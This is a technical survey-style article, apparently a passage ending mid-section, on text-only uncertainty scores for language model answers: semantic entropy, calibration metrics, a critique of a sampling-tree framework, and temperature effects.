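# Model-agnostic uncertainty quantification for language model outputs

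## What a text-only uncertainty measure takes in and gives back

A large language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Uncertainty quantification is the attempt to give each output a numerical score that separates right answers from wrong ones, at least on average. Model-agnostic methods define scores that apply across language models, and the strictest of these methods use only the text that the model returns.

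People want an uncertainty score for each answer so that they can treat answers differently. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists some options, including declining to answer, checking the answer against an outside source, and passing the question to a stronger model or a human expert. A model's average accuracy on a test cannot guide that choice because it is the same for every question. An experiment in *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) illustrates the possible gain. LLaMA, an early model from Meta, answered about 62% of trivia questions correctly. Keeping only the half on which its repeated answers agreed best raised the accuracy to around 90%.

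### What the scorer can read

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are an obvious basis for an uncertainty score, but not every user can see them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes only two and counts token probabilities as internal information.

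| What the scorer can read | Name with three levels | Name with two levels | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | black-box | black-box | share of repeated answers that agree |
| Answers and token probabilities | gray-box | white-box | probability of the whole answer |
| Weights and internal states as well | white-box | white-box | distance of an internal state from those seen in training |

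The labels vary more than the table suggests. P(True), a well-known method, prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and estimates the probability of a yes. Kang and colleagues classify it as black-box and Ou and colleagues as white-box, while Lin and colleagues remark that it may need only text if the query is repeated many times. Semantic entropy, the entropy of sampled answers after grouping by meaning, is likewise labeled gray-box, white-box or black-box, depending on whether the groups are weighted by token probabilities or by the number of answers in each. The access level therefore depends on a method's particular formula and implementation.

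Some of the strongest hosted models return only text, without token probabilities. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, instructs developers to remove the request fields for these probabilities ("logprobs") unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but a user who turns reasoning off to get probabilities is scoring answers produced without reasoning, when they probably meant to use the model with it. The same rule applies to temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is.

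Anthropic offers a compatibility layer through which developers can call its Claude models with OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, that layer ignores a request for token probabilities, and for most unsupported fields it does so without raising an error. (The page describes the layer and not Anthropic's own interface.)

Access to token probabilities can also change from one model version to the next. Microsoft's documentation from the period of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini listed token probabilities among the features that reasoning models did not support. Later, in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer reported getting some back from GPT-5.1 while other GPT-5 models returned an error. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini had to drop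 the logprobs field and asked about other ways to score confidence. Forum posts are weak evidence about company policy, but these show that users whose confidence score depends on token probabilities can lose it when they change models.

### Model-agnostic and text-only are different properties

Writers often run the two terms together; Ou and colleagues, for instance, count being model-agnostic among the advantages of black-box methods. But "model-agnostic" concerns how someone defines a measure, and "text-only" concerns the data needed to compute it. Sequence entropy makes the difference plain. Lin and colleagues write it as

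$$U(x) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\,\log p(s \mid x), \qquad p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

where x is the prompt, the sum runs over every possible answer s, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has probability 0.72. Nothing in the formula refers to any particular model. It means the same for LLaMA as for GPT-6 Astra, so it is model-agnostic, and yet nobody outside OpenAI can evaluate it for GPT-6 Astra.

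A measure can also use only text and still be specific to one model. Wang and Zhang describe APRICOT, which trains a separate predictor to estimate how likely the target model (the one being scored) is to be right, using only the question and the generated text. Because the predictor learns from one model's record of right and wrong answers, there is no reason to expect it to fit another model without new training.

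### Five answers, five steps

Suppose that someone asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" five times and receives these answers:

- Canberra.
- The capital of Australia is Canberra.
- Australia's capital city is Canberra.
- Sydney.
- It's Sydney.

Three of the five mean Canberra, which is correct, and two mean Sydney. The example is invented, but the pattern is typical of what a text-only measure has to work with. Getting from the prompt to a score that someone can trust takes up to five steps, of which Lin and colleagues set out the first three:

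1. Query the target model several times and keep the answers. Here there are five.
2. Compare the answers with one another. Five answers make ten pairs; four of these agree in meaning and six do not.
3. Aggregate the comparisons into one number, for example the number of distinct meanings, which is 2.
4. Rescale that number if it has to serve as a probability, using other questions whose right answers are known.
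5. Evaluate the score on a further set of questions, by checking how well it predicts which answers are right.

Some measures skip steps. A stated confidence, for instance, is a probability that the model writes next to its answer, so it needs no comparison. For the other measures, comparing answers by meaning is hard to avoid. The five answers are all different as strings, so the entropy computed from their frequencies is log 5, or about 1.61 (natural logarithms, here and below), the same as it would be for five different cities.

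The third step can yield two kinds of function, which Lin and colleagues distinguished for text-only access. An uncertainty score U(x) depends only on the prompt x and is higher when the answers vary more. A confidence score C(x, y) depends on the prompt and one answer y, and is higher when y is more likely to be correct. They illustrate the difference with a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance σ² is an uncertainty, and −|y − μ|/σ, which falls as y moves away from the mean, is a confidence in the value y.

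In the Australian example, U(x) = 2 whichever answer the user received. A confidence score might be the share of the five answers that mean the same as y, which is 3/5 for "Canberra." and 2/5 for "It's Sydney." The uncertainty score indicates that the question is doubtful, but it can't be used to choose between the two cities.

Lin and colleagues consider it a mistake to use U(x) to predict whether a single answer is right, as earlier work often did. They drew twenty answers per question, rejected more and more of the least trusted ones, and measured the average accuracy of the rest. Scores specific to an answer usually did better than scores for the whole question, but not always. With LLaMA2 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about given passages, one of their confidence scores reached 89.8 out of 100 on individual answers, while an uncertainty score reached 90.2. The logical case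 for C(x, y) seems stronger to me than the measured gain.

Wang and Zhang, who compare 24 text-only methods, use the same two functions. They note that when a method yields only U(x), the answer shown to the user often comes from a separate query at low temperature, so it may not be among the answers used to compute the score. To compare all the methods, they convert each uncertainty into a confidence with a monotone transformation, which reverses the scale but still gives one number per prompt. Notation does not always distinguish the two functions, since Kang and colleagues write U for both the score of a question and the score of a question with its answer.

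### The comparison brings in another model

Software needs a rule or an auxiliary model to recognise that "Sydney." and "It's Sydney." agree. The auxiliary model is commonly an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts and returns the probabilities that one implies the other, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Lin and colleagues give two reasons why using such a model is compatible with text-only access. First, judging entailment is much easier than answering questions, so the auxiliary model can be small and does not need the target model's knowledge. Second, the auxiliary model's probabilities are its normal output, whereas the target model's probabilities may be unavailable.

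Both reasons hold, but the score now also depends on the auxiliary model e, so U(x; e) would be more accurate notation. In the example, the number of meanings is 2 if e recognises all four matching pairs, but 3 if it fails to match "Sydney." with "It's Sydney.", even though the target model and the five answers are the same.

In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model was asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating and gave ten mostly poor answers, including "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". The measured uncertainty was low when the researchers treated answers as similar unless they contradicted each other, but high when they required entailment. Both measurements used the same classifier but different outputs from it. Across their experiments, this choice of similarity made more difference than the choice of aggregation formula. Such a measure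 is therefore agnostic only about the target model, and a complete definition must specify the auxiliary model and which of its outputs is used.

### Two sources of variation

Answers can vary because the question allows several or because the model has not learned the right one. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, and further training would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data or a better model could reduce. Lin and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, as of 2023. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season.

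Kang and colleagues give the standard decomposition. Imagine many versions of a model, with different parameters w, all plausible given the training data D. Then

$$\underbrace{H(p(y \mid x, D))}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\,[H(p(y \mid x, w))]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y, w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric term is the average entropy within a version. The epistemic term, the mutual information between answer and parameters, measures how far the versions disagree. With two equally plausible versions:

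- Both answer "2017" half the time and "2018" half the time: total 0.69, aleatoric 0.69, epistemic 0.
- One always answers "Canberra" and the other always "Sydney": total 0.69, aleatoric 0, epistemic 0.69.

A user of a hosted model has only one version of it, so they cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty this way. Lin and colleagues use only the total, arguing that among similarly open questions, a ranking by total uncertainty should still follow the epistemic part. Wang and Zhang argue that repeated answers to an unchanged prompt mainly reflect aleatoric uncertainty, and that rewording the prompt adds information about epistemic uncertainty.

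This disagreement is partly about terminology. Australia has only one capital, so a model that alternates between two cities lacks knowledge, but the formula counts variation within a single version of the model as aleatoric. Ou and colleagues find the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too crude for language models and instead classify uncertainty by where randomness enters: the prompt, the parameters, the token probabilities or the procedure that picks tokens. The user sees the same score for a three-to-two split over the Eagles as for one over Australia, although only the Australia answers include an error.

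### Checking a score against the truth

Wang and Zhang state two conditions for a good confidence score. The first is discrimination: of two answers, the one with the higher score should be more likely to be correct. The other is calibration, or

$$P(y \text{ is correct} \mid C(x, y) = q) = q,$$

so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. A score can meet the calibration condition and still be useless for choosing between answers. If a model is right 70% of the time, a constant score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated and ranks nothing.

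Three metrics measure how well these conditions are met. Four answers to different questions can illustrate how the metrics work. The answers have confidences 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.35, and only the first and third are correct.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

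- The correct answers (0.95, 0.65) and incorrect ones (0.85, 0.35) form four pairs.
- The correct answer scores higher in three of them, so AUROC = 3/4 = 0.75.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. A lower ECE means better calibration. Wang and Zhang use ten bins.

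- With ten equal bins, each of the four answers has a bin to itself, and the gaps are 0.05, 0.85, 0.35 and 0.35.
- ECE = (0.05 + 0.85 + 0.35 + 0.35)/4 = 0.40.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower scores are better, and squaring penalizes confident errors heavily.

- The squared differences are 0.0025, 0.7225, 0.1225 and 0.1225.
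- Their average is 0.24, and the one confident error accounts for about three quarters of it.

Halving all four confidences leaves AUROC at 0.75, because their order does not change. ECE falls to 0.24, but this apparent improvement occurs only because two of the answers now share a bin and their errors partly cancel. If they were in separate bins, ECE would be 0.45. Four answers are far too few for this metric. Wang and Zhang evaluate on 500 questions per dataset, which still leaves an average of only 50 per bin.

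AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it applies directly to a raw count such as "two distinct meanings" once the sign is reversed. ECE and the Brier score require numbers between 0 and 1 that are meant as probabilities, so raw counts must be rescaled before computing them.

All three also depend on a correctness judge, the rule or model that decides which answers count as right. For open-ended questions, Wang and Zhang used GPT-5.1. Lin and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo, counted answers it rated above 0.7 as correct, and found by manual checking that about 95% of its judgments were right. The metrics treat the remaining 5% as errors in the uncertainty score.

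## One formal definition for many measures: the sampling tree

Uncertainty measures for language models differ in which answers they count, how they compare two answers, and how they turn the comparisons into a number. In *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) propose a formula with a separate slot for each of these choices, which would show exactly where two measures differ. They argue that many published measures are special cases of this formula. The slots are useful for describing measures, but the formula is flawed because it does not yield semantic entropy, which they list as a special case.

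### From prompt to interpretation

Someone who wants to know the capital of Scotland might type "What is the capital of Scotland?" or just "capital scotland". The model might answer "It is Edinburgh." or, through an unlucky draw, "Glasgow". A person or another model then reads the answer and forms a judgment. Herbold and Lemmerich treat these stages as one random process that generates the prompt X, then the output Y, then the interpretation Z, token by token from left to right, with a marker at the end of each stage. They assume that even a reader's unspoken judgment can be put into words, and so is also a sequence of tokens.

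The sampling tree contains every course this process could take. Its root is the empty text, and every other node is a text written so far. The edge leading to each node is labeled with the probability of that text's last token given the earlier ones. As in the formula for sequence entropy, multiplying the probabilities along the path from the root to v gives p(v), the probability of the whole sequence v.

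By the chain rule, the entropy of the whole process splits into one term per stage:

$$H(X,Y,Z) = H(X) + H(Y \mid X) + H(Z \mid X, Y).$$

Most measures concern only the middle term, usually for a single prompt. Herbold and Lemmerich ask analysts to state which stages they varied and which they held fixed. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether a high score came from the model's sampling or from rewording the question.

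### Filters and objectives

A filter f gives each sequence a whole number, the number of times it counts:

$$f: \mathcal{V} \to \{0, 1, 2, \dots\},$$

where 𝒱 is the set of all finite token sequences. Most filters use only 0 and 1, and so simply keep or drop a sequence. For example:

- A prefix filter keeps sequences that begin with a given text, such as one particular prompt.
- An end-of-output filter keeps complete answers and drops fragments and interpretations.
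- A suffix filter keeps sequences with a given ending, which helps if the question is how likely a certain outcome is.

Multiplying two filters gives a filter that keeps only what both keep. For example, multiplying a prefix filter by an end-of-output filter keeps only the complete answers to one prompt.

An objective o gives each pair of sequences a number for how closely they are related:

$$o: \mathcal{V} \times \mathcal{V} \to [0, \infty).$$

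Herbold and Lemmerich describe three families. Under exact equality, o is 1 for identical sequences and 0 otherwise. Under hard clustering, it is 1 for sequences in the same group, such as those with the same meaning. Under soft clustering, it is a degree of similarity between 0 and 1. The relation can also be based on something other than meaning, such as tone.

The filter and the objective together turn the tree's probabilities into objective-weighted probabilities:

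$$p^{o,f}(v) = \frac{f(v)\sum_{v'} o(v,v')\,p(v')}{\sum_{u} f(u) \sum_{v'} o(u,v')\,p(v')},$$

with all sums over the sequences that pass the filter. The numerator adds up the probabilities of all sequences related to v, each in proportion to how closely it is related. The denominator rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The objective-weighted entropy is then the usual entropy of these numbers:

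$$H^{o,f} = -\sum_{v} p^{o,f}(v) \log p^{o,f}(v).$$

The formulas above are a slightly charitable reading of the original definition. Herbold and Lemmerich weight the probability on each edge and then multiply the weighted values along the path. Taken literally, this fails for complete answers, because an unfinished prefix does not pass the end-of-output filter, so its weighted value is 0 and so is the product. The formulas above instead let a node hold a whole sequence and its joint probability, an option that Herbold and Lemmerich suggest later in the paper for a different purpose.

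### Known measures as special cases

The table shows how Herbold and Lemmerich obtain familiar measures by filling the two slots.

| Measure | Sequences that pass the filter | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the last token | same prefix and same length as a reference sequence | exact equality |
| Sequence entropy | complete answers to one prompt | exact equality |
| Semantic entropy | complete answers to one prompt | hard clustering by meaning |
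| Kernel measures | complete answers to one prompt | soft clustering by similarity |
| Prompt-sensitivity measures | complete answers to any prompt in a chosen set | exact equality or similarity |

Moving from sequence entropy to semantic entropy changes only the objective, and moving to prompt sensitivity changes the filter. A user could also combine choices that no published measure has combined. Herbold and Lemmerich suggest an objective with hard clustering for tasks with well-separated answers, such as multiple-choice questions, and one with soft clustering for tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as essays and summaries.

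There are also options in between. *SAGE* (2026) compares responses partly by their final answers, using the similarity

$$K = c + (1-c)\,K_{\text{same}},$$

where K_same is 1 if the final answers match and 0 if they do not. At c = 0, responses with different final answers count as completely unrelated. At c = 1, the final answer makes no difference and only the similarity of the texts remains. The reason for allowing values in between is that a strict 0 may push responses too far apart.

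For prompt sensitivity, the tree requires the probability that a user would phrase the question in each particular way. Nobody knows these probabilities. Someone who picks five phrasings and draws ten answers to each is implicitly treating the phrasings as equally likely. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) instead models the distribution of inputs given an output and measures how much those inputs vary in meaning. It also lets the user choose how to represent texts as vectors, how to alter the prompt and which similarity metric to use.

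### Counts in place of probabilities

Even with full access to a model, nobody can add up the whole tree. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, about the size of one that OpenAI uses, allows around 10⁵³ different answers of ten tokens. Herbold and Lemmerich therefore add an estimation filter f̂, which selects the part of the tree that enters the computation. They describe three kinds:

- A top-k filter keeps the k most likely tokens at each step. With k = 5, about 9.8 million ten-token answers remain.
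- A probability-mass filter keeps, at each step, the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen share, such as 95%.
- Monte Carlo simulation draws r answers at random, and f̂(v) is the number of times that v came up.

Top-k and probability-mass filters require token probabilities, so a user with text-only access can use only Monte Carlo sampling. The case k = 1 is a partial exception, because if the model has a temperature setting, a value near zero makes it follow the most likely token at each step. The tree also depends on the decoding settings. Herbold and Lemmerich remark that changing the temperature amounts to using a different language model.

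Their formula for estimated probabilities multiplies each Monte Carlo count by the probability of the sequence. That probability is unavailable with text-only access, and multiplying by it is a mistake even when it is available, because the counts already reflect it. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and ten draws give counts of 3, 3 and 4. The plain shares 3/10, 3/10 and 4/10 are correct, but under exact equality, multiplying and rescaling gives 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47. More draws would not help, because the method converges on the rescaled squares of the probabilities.

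The usual text-only estimate is therefore

$$\hat p(v) = \frac{\text{number of times } v \text{ was drawn}}{r},$$

and for a group of answers it is the share of draws that fall in the group. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, call semantic entropy computed from such shares "discrete semantic entropy". They also provide some evidence on what is lost by not seeing the probabilities. With ten answers per question, they compared the two versions on five datasets for each of two large models, Llama 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct. In all ten comparisons the AUROCs differed by at most 0.01, which is less than the margin of error. Ten draws give only a rough estimate of any probability, but for ranking these models' answers the rough estimate did about as well.

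### Three answers as a test

Suppose that a model has exactly three possible answers to the question about Australia's capital:

- "Canberra." with probability 0.3
- "It's Canberra." with probability 0.3
- "Sydney." with probability 0.4

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced semantic entropy, first adds up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning and then takes the entropy of the sums. Canberra has 0.6 and Sydney 0.4, so the result is

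$$-0.6 \log 0.6 - 0.4 \log 0.4 \approx 0.67.$$

The tree formula with hard clustering gives a different result:

1. The numerator for each Canberra answer is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. For "Sydney." it is 0.4.
2. These add up to 1.6. Dividing by 1.6 gives 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25.
3. The entropy of those three numbers is about 1.08.

The formula counts Canberra's total of 0.6 twice, once for each wording, because it takes the entropy over the three sequences instead of the two meanings, as semantic entropy requires. Without any grouping, the entropy would be 1.09, so the hard clustering has almost no effect.

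This kind of discrepancy matters mainly because it can reverse the order of questions by uncertainty. For example, a model might always answer one question "Canberra", in five equally likely wordings, and answer another "2017" half the time and "2018" the other half. Semantic entropy is 0 for the first question and 0.69 for the second. The objective-weighted entropy is log 5, or 1.61, for the first and 0.69 for the second, so the question with the stable answer appears more uncertain.

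Grouping can even raise the score. If the only two possible answers mean the same thing and have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69. This happens because a wording the model rarely uses gets as much weight as its usual one. On the full tree, where a meaning can have infinitely many wordings, the denominator is infinite.

Herbold and Lemmerich also give a simplified formula for hard clustering, in which the denominator is the number of pairs of sequences in the same group. This example has five such pairs, counting both orders and each sequence paired with itself. The formula gives 0.12, 0.12 and 0.08, which do not sum to 1.

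The paper appears to have no later version, so these formulas remain uncorrected. The error does not affect earlier work on semantic entropy, such as *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), because that work does not rely on the tree. The error would affect anyone who implemented the general formula to compute semantic entropy.

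### Repairing the formula

The simplest repair is to group answers by meaning before computing the entropy. If φ maps each answer to its meaning, the entropy should be that of φ(Y), not of a reweighted Y. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) groups answers this way and adds a leftover state for those that fit none of the meanings declared in advance. The paper calls the probability of this state "unexpressed mass". In the Australian example, a reply such as "It depends what you mean by capital" could go there.

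Grouping first works only for hard clusters. For degrees of similarity, there is an older entropy from the study of biological diversity, due to Leinster and Cobbold, which Miller (2026), in *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference*, develops further. It uses the same sum as the tree's numerator but puts it only inside the logarithm:

$$H_K(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log \tau(v), \qquad \tau(v) = \sum_{v'} K(v,v')\,p(v').$$

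Miller calls τ(v) the typicality of v. It is the expected similarity between v and a randomly drawn answer. In the example, τ is 0.6 for both Canberra answers and 0.4 for "Sydney.", so

$$H_K = -0.3 \log 0.6 - 0.3 \log 0.6 - 0.4 \log 0.4 \approx 0.67,$$

as it should be. Miller proves that this always happens: when K is 1 within groups and 0 between them, the result equals the entropy over the groups. When K is 1 only for identical answers, it equals ordinary entropy. Similarity between possible answers can only lower the result, whereas in the tree formula it can also raise it.

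A second way of handling degrees of similarity uses a matrix. Nikitin and colleagues object that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". Their measure, Kernel Language Entropy, starts from a matrix of similarities between the answers, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1, and requires that none of its eigenvalues be negative. The eigenvalues then also sum to 1, and the measure is their entropy:

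$$\text{VNE}(K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i.$$

This is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics. For the three answers, one suitable matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.3s & 0 \\ 0.3s & 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix},$$

where s is the similarity of the two Canberra answers. Its eigenvalues are 0.3(1 + s), 0.3(1 − s) and 0.4. At s = 1 they are 0.6, 0 and 0.4, and the entropy is again 0.67. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a matrix with this property exists for any grouping.

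Herbold and Lemmerich count Kernel Language Entropy as the soft-clustering case of their tree, but the two are different quantities because Kernel Language Entropy is the entropy of eigenvalues and the tree's version is the entropy of reweighted probabilities. The table compares the three definitions as the two Canberra answers go from unrelated to equivalent.

| Entropy of the three answers | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
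|---|---|---|---|
| Tree formula | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Similarity-sensitive entropy | 1.09 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Von Neumann entropy | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.67 |

As s increases, similarity-sensitive entropy and von Neumann entropy both go from sequence entropy to semantic entropy, but they take different values in between. The tree formula stays near its starting value. Anyone reporting a soft-similarity score therefore needs to name the formula as well as the similarity, because the same answers with s = 0.5 can give 0.85 or 1.01 depending on the formula.

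### Uncertainty as expected loss

Entropy is not the only possible starting point. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, begin with what the user stands to lose. Let r(y′, y) be the loss if the model returns y′ when y would have been correct, for example 1 minus the similarity of the two. The uncertainty about a prompt x is the smallest expected loss that any candidate answer can achieve:

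$$R(x) = \min_{y'} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)} \, r(y', y).$$

The expectation is taken over the model's own answers as if they were draws from the truth, and sampled answers are enough to estimate it. The definition is broad. It gives the variance for numerical answers with squared error, and entropy when the "answer" is a whole probability distribution and the loss is logarithmic.

When the loss is 1 minus similarity, this definition uses the same typicality τ as similarity-sensitive entropy. Four different scores then follow from the values 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 in the Canberra example:

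- The typicality τ(y) is itself a confidence score C(x, y), which is 0.6 for "Canberra." and 0.4 for "Sydney."
- The average of −log τ is semantic entropy, 0.67.
- One minus the largest τ is Wang and Holmes's uncertainty if the model returns the best available answer, 0.40.
- One minus the average τ is the expected loss if the model returns a randomly drawn answer, 0.48.

The last two differ even though the model and the question are the same. Wang and Holmes conclude that the uncertainty measure should match how the system picks its answer. The choice of similarity also affects which answer is best. Under exact equality, the best answer is "Sydney.", the most likely single string, with an expected loss of 0.6. When answers are compared by meaning, Canberra is best and the expected loss falls to 0.4.

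Wang and Holmes also question whether equivalence of meaning is always the right comparison. Suppose a model gives nearly all its probability to one answer, but its responses support that answer with different facts, each sufficient by itself. Few of the responses will entail one another, so semantic entropy will be about as high as if the answers themselves varied widely. A similarity function that compares only the answers avoids this. Their definition lets the user choose the function, which for machine translation might be a standard score for word overlap. They acknowledge that the expected loss is the model's own estimate, so a less principled formula may predict errors better when the model's probabilities are very inaccurate.

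*Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) gives the most permissive definition, in which an uncertainty measure is any function, possibly random, that assigns a number to a prompt and an output for a given model. This covers every measure mentioned so far, including confidence that the model states in words. But because the definition is so broad, it cannot be used to show how two measures are related.

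### Splitting the total into parts

A single entropy over a set of prompts mixes two kinds of variation: answers may differ from one prompt to another, or among repeated answers to the same prompt. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, separate them with a theorem that holds for any concave function H of a probability distribution. Concave here means that mixing distributions never gives a value below the average of their separate values. For answers Y and any other variable W,

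$$H(P_Y) = \mathbb{E}_W\big[H(P_{Y \mid W})\big] + B, \qquad B \ge 0.$$

The first term is the average uncertainty once W is known. B, called the Bregman information, measures how much the distribution of answers changes with W. The equation is true almost by definition, since B is the total uncertainty minus the average. Concavity guarantees that B is never negative.

Walha and colleagues use the example question of who has won the most World Series in baseball. The question could be about teams or players, and W is a clarification of which is meant. If a model always answers "The New York Yankees" to the team version and "Yogi Berra" to the player version, the average uncertainty within a version is 0. If the two versions are equally likely and their answers are completely dissimilar, B and the total uncertainty are both 0.69.

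They call B aleatoric, because it comes from the ambiguity of the question, and the average within a version epistemic. This reverses the labels of the standard decomposition, in which W stands for different versions of the model and disagreement between them is epistemic. The algebra is the same in both cases. The labels depend only on what the scorer varies, so a reported "epistemic uncertainty" means little without that information.

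Any concave H will do, including Shannon entropy and von Neumann entropy. Similarity-sensitive entropy is less safe. Miller notes that it is not concave for some similarities, even with only three possible answers. B could then be negative, and learning what the question meant could increase the expected uncertainty. This problem does not arise with hard groups or with only two possible answers.

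Walha and colleagues choose von Neumann entropy and call the resulting method Spectral Uncertainty. It needs only text from the target model:

1. GPT-4o writes up to ten clarifications of the question.
2. The target model answers each clarification ten times.
3. An embedding model, which represents texts as vectors, supplies the similarities between the answers.
4. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrices give the total and its two parts.

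They tested how well the aleatoric part distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones. On AmbigInst, a synthetic set of instructions, its AUROC was 0.86 for both target models, Phi-4 and LLaMA 4 Maverick, while the best competing methods reached 0.76 and 0.70. On 200 real questions from AmbigQA, the lead was smaller, at 0.69 against 0.63 for Phi-4 and 0.604 against 0.595 for LLaMA 4.

The total improved less on other methods at predicting wrong answers. For Phi-4, it scored 0.92 on TriviaQA, ahead of 0.89 for the next-best method, but on Natural Questions it scored 0.82, slightly behind Kernel Language Entropy at 0.83. Spectral Uncertainty used up to a hundred answers per question, while Kernel Language Entropy used ten. The extra answers seem justified if the user wants to know whether to ask for clarification, but harder to justify if they only want to know whether to trust the answer.

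### What the tree leaves out

Herbold and Lemmerich acknowledge several omissions, including stated confidence. They consider leaving it out reasonable because models tend to be overconfident, but that argument concerns the quality of such scores rather than whether a general framework should include them. When a model writes "80% sure", those words are part of the output and so have a place in the tree, but the framework has no rule for reading them as a number.

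The tree also assumes a fixed model. Ou and colleagues write the output as

$$y = f_{\text{decoding}}\big(P(x, \theta)\big),$$

where P stands for the token probabilities, and allow the parameters θ to be random. Herbold and Lemmerich could do the same by making every edge probability conditional on the parameters, and they say so, but they leave it as an extension. The choice of filter and objective is a further source of uncertainty that they mention without modeling.

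Bayesian measures are missing too, and Herbold and Lemmerich cite Wang and Holmes's as the example. It includes the expected loss and, for prompts that contain worked examples, an estimate of the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The model first writes answers to additional example questions. The scorer adds these to the prompt and checks how far the expected loss on the original question falls. If it doesn't fall, more examples would not help and the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. This requires only text, but a single filter and objective cannot express the comparison between the tree before and after the additions.

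The largest gap that Herbold and Lemmerich identify is in research on the last stage, interpretation. Studies of models as judges mostly measure how often the verdicts are wrong. They rarely measure the entropy of the verdicts, or whether readers reduce the uncertainty of the outputs, pass it on or add to it. In the tree, any of these can happen. If a model always gives the same hedged reply, and half of its readers take it as a yes and half as a no, the entropy of the output is 0 and that of the interpretation is 0.69. If the model words its reply differently every time but every reader takes it as a yes, the output has high entropy and the interpretation has none.

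## Drawing the sampled answers: settings that belong to the measure

A model that answers "Canberra" three times and "Sydney" twice might answer "Canberra" all five times at a lower temperature. The uncertainty score would fall, although the question and the model were the same. Leaving aside the auxiliary model, a fuller notation for the score is

$$U(x;\, M, c, a, T, r),$$

where M is the exact version of the target model, c is the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's question), a is the reasoning effort, T is the temperature and r is the number of sampled answers. For a hosted model the date matters too, because the provider can change the model behind a name.

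### Temperature

Temperature acts on every choice of token. If a token t has probability p(t) at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

$$p_T(t) = \frac{p(t)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose that a model chooses between the tokens "Canberra" and "Sydney", with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1.

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
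| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The model has no more information about Australia in the last row than in the first. *LLM4Trust* (2026) ran several models five times at each temperature on a difficult task, and likewise found that lower temperatures made the answers more consistent but had no clear relation to accuracy. The same level of agreement can therefore go with different error rates at different temperatures.

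Some measures react to temperature much more than others. *Inv-Entropy* counts the questions on which a score rises when the temperature does. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on TriviaQA, going from 0.3 to 1.4 raised the paper's own measure on 93% of questions and semantic entropy on only 26%. Semantic entropy from a few answers can take only a few values, and it stays at 0 as long as all the answers mean the same. (This test needs no correct answers, but for that reason it can't show whether a score predicts errors.)

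No single temperature works best for every model and task. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) computed semantic entropy at a range of fixed temperatures and checked how well it predicted errors. For Falcon-40B, the best temperature was 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. For Falcon-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, it was 1.0. Finding the best temperature requires questions with known answers, and the search must be repeated for each new model or task.

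Their method avoids the search by spreading the answers over several temperatures:

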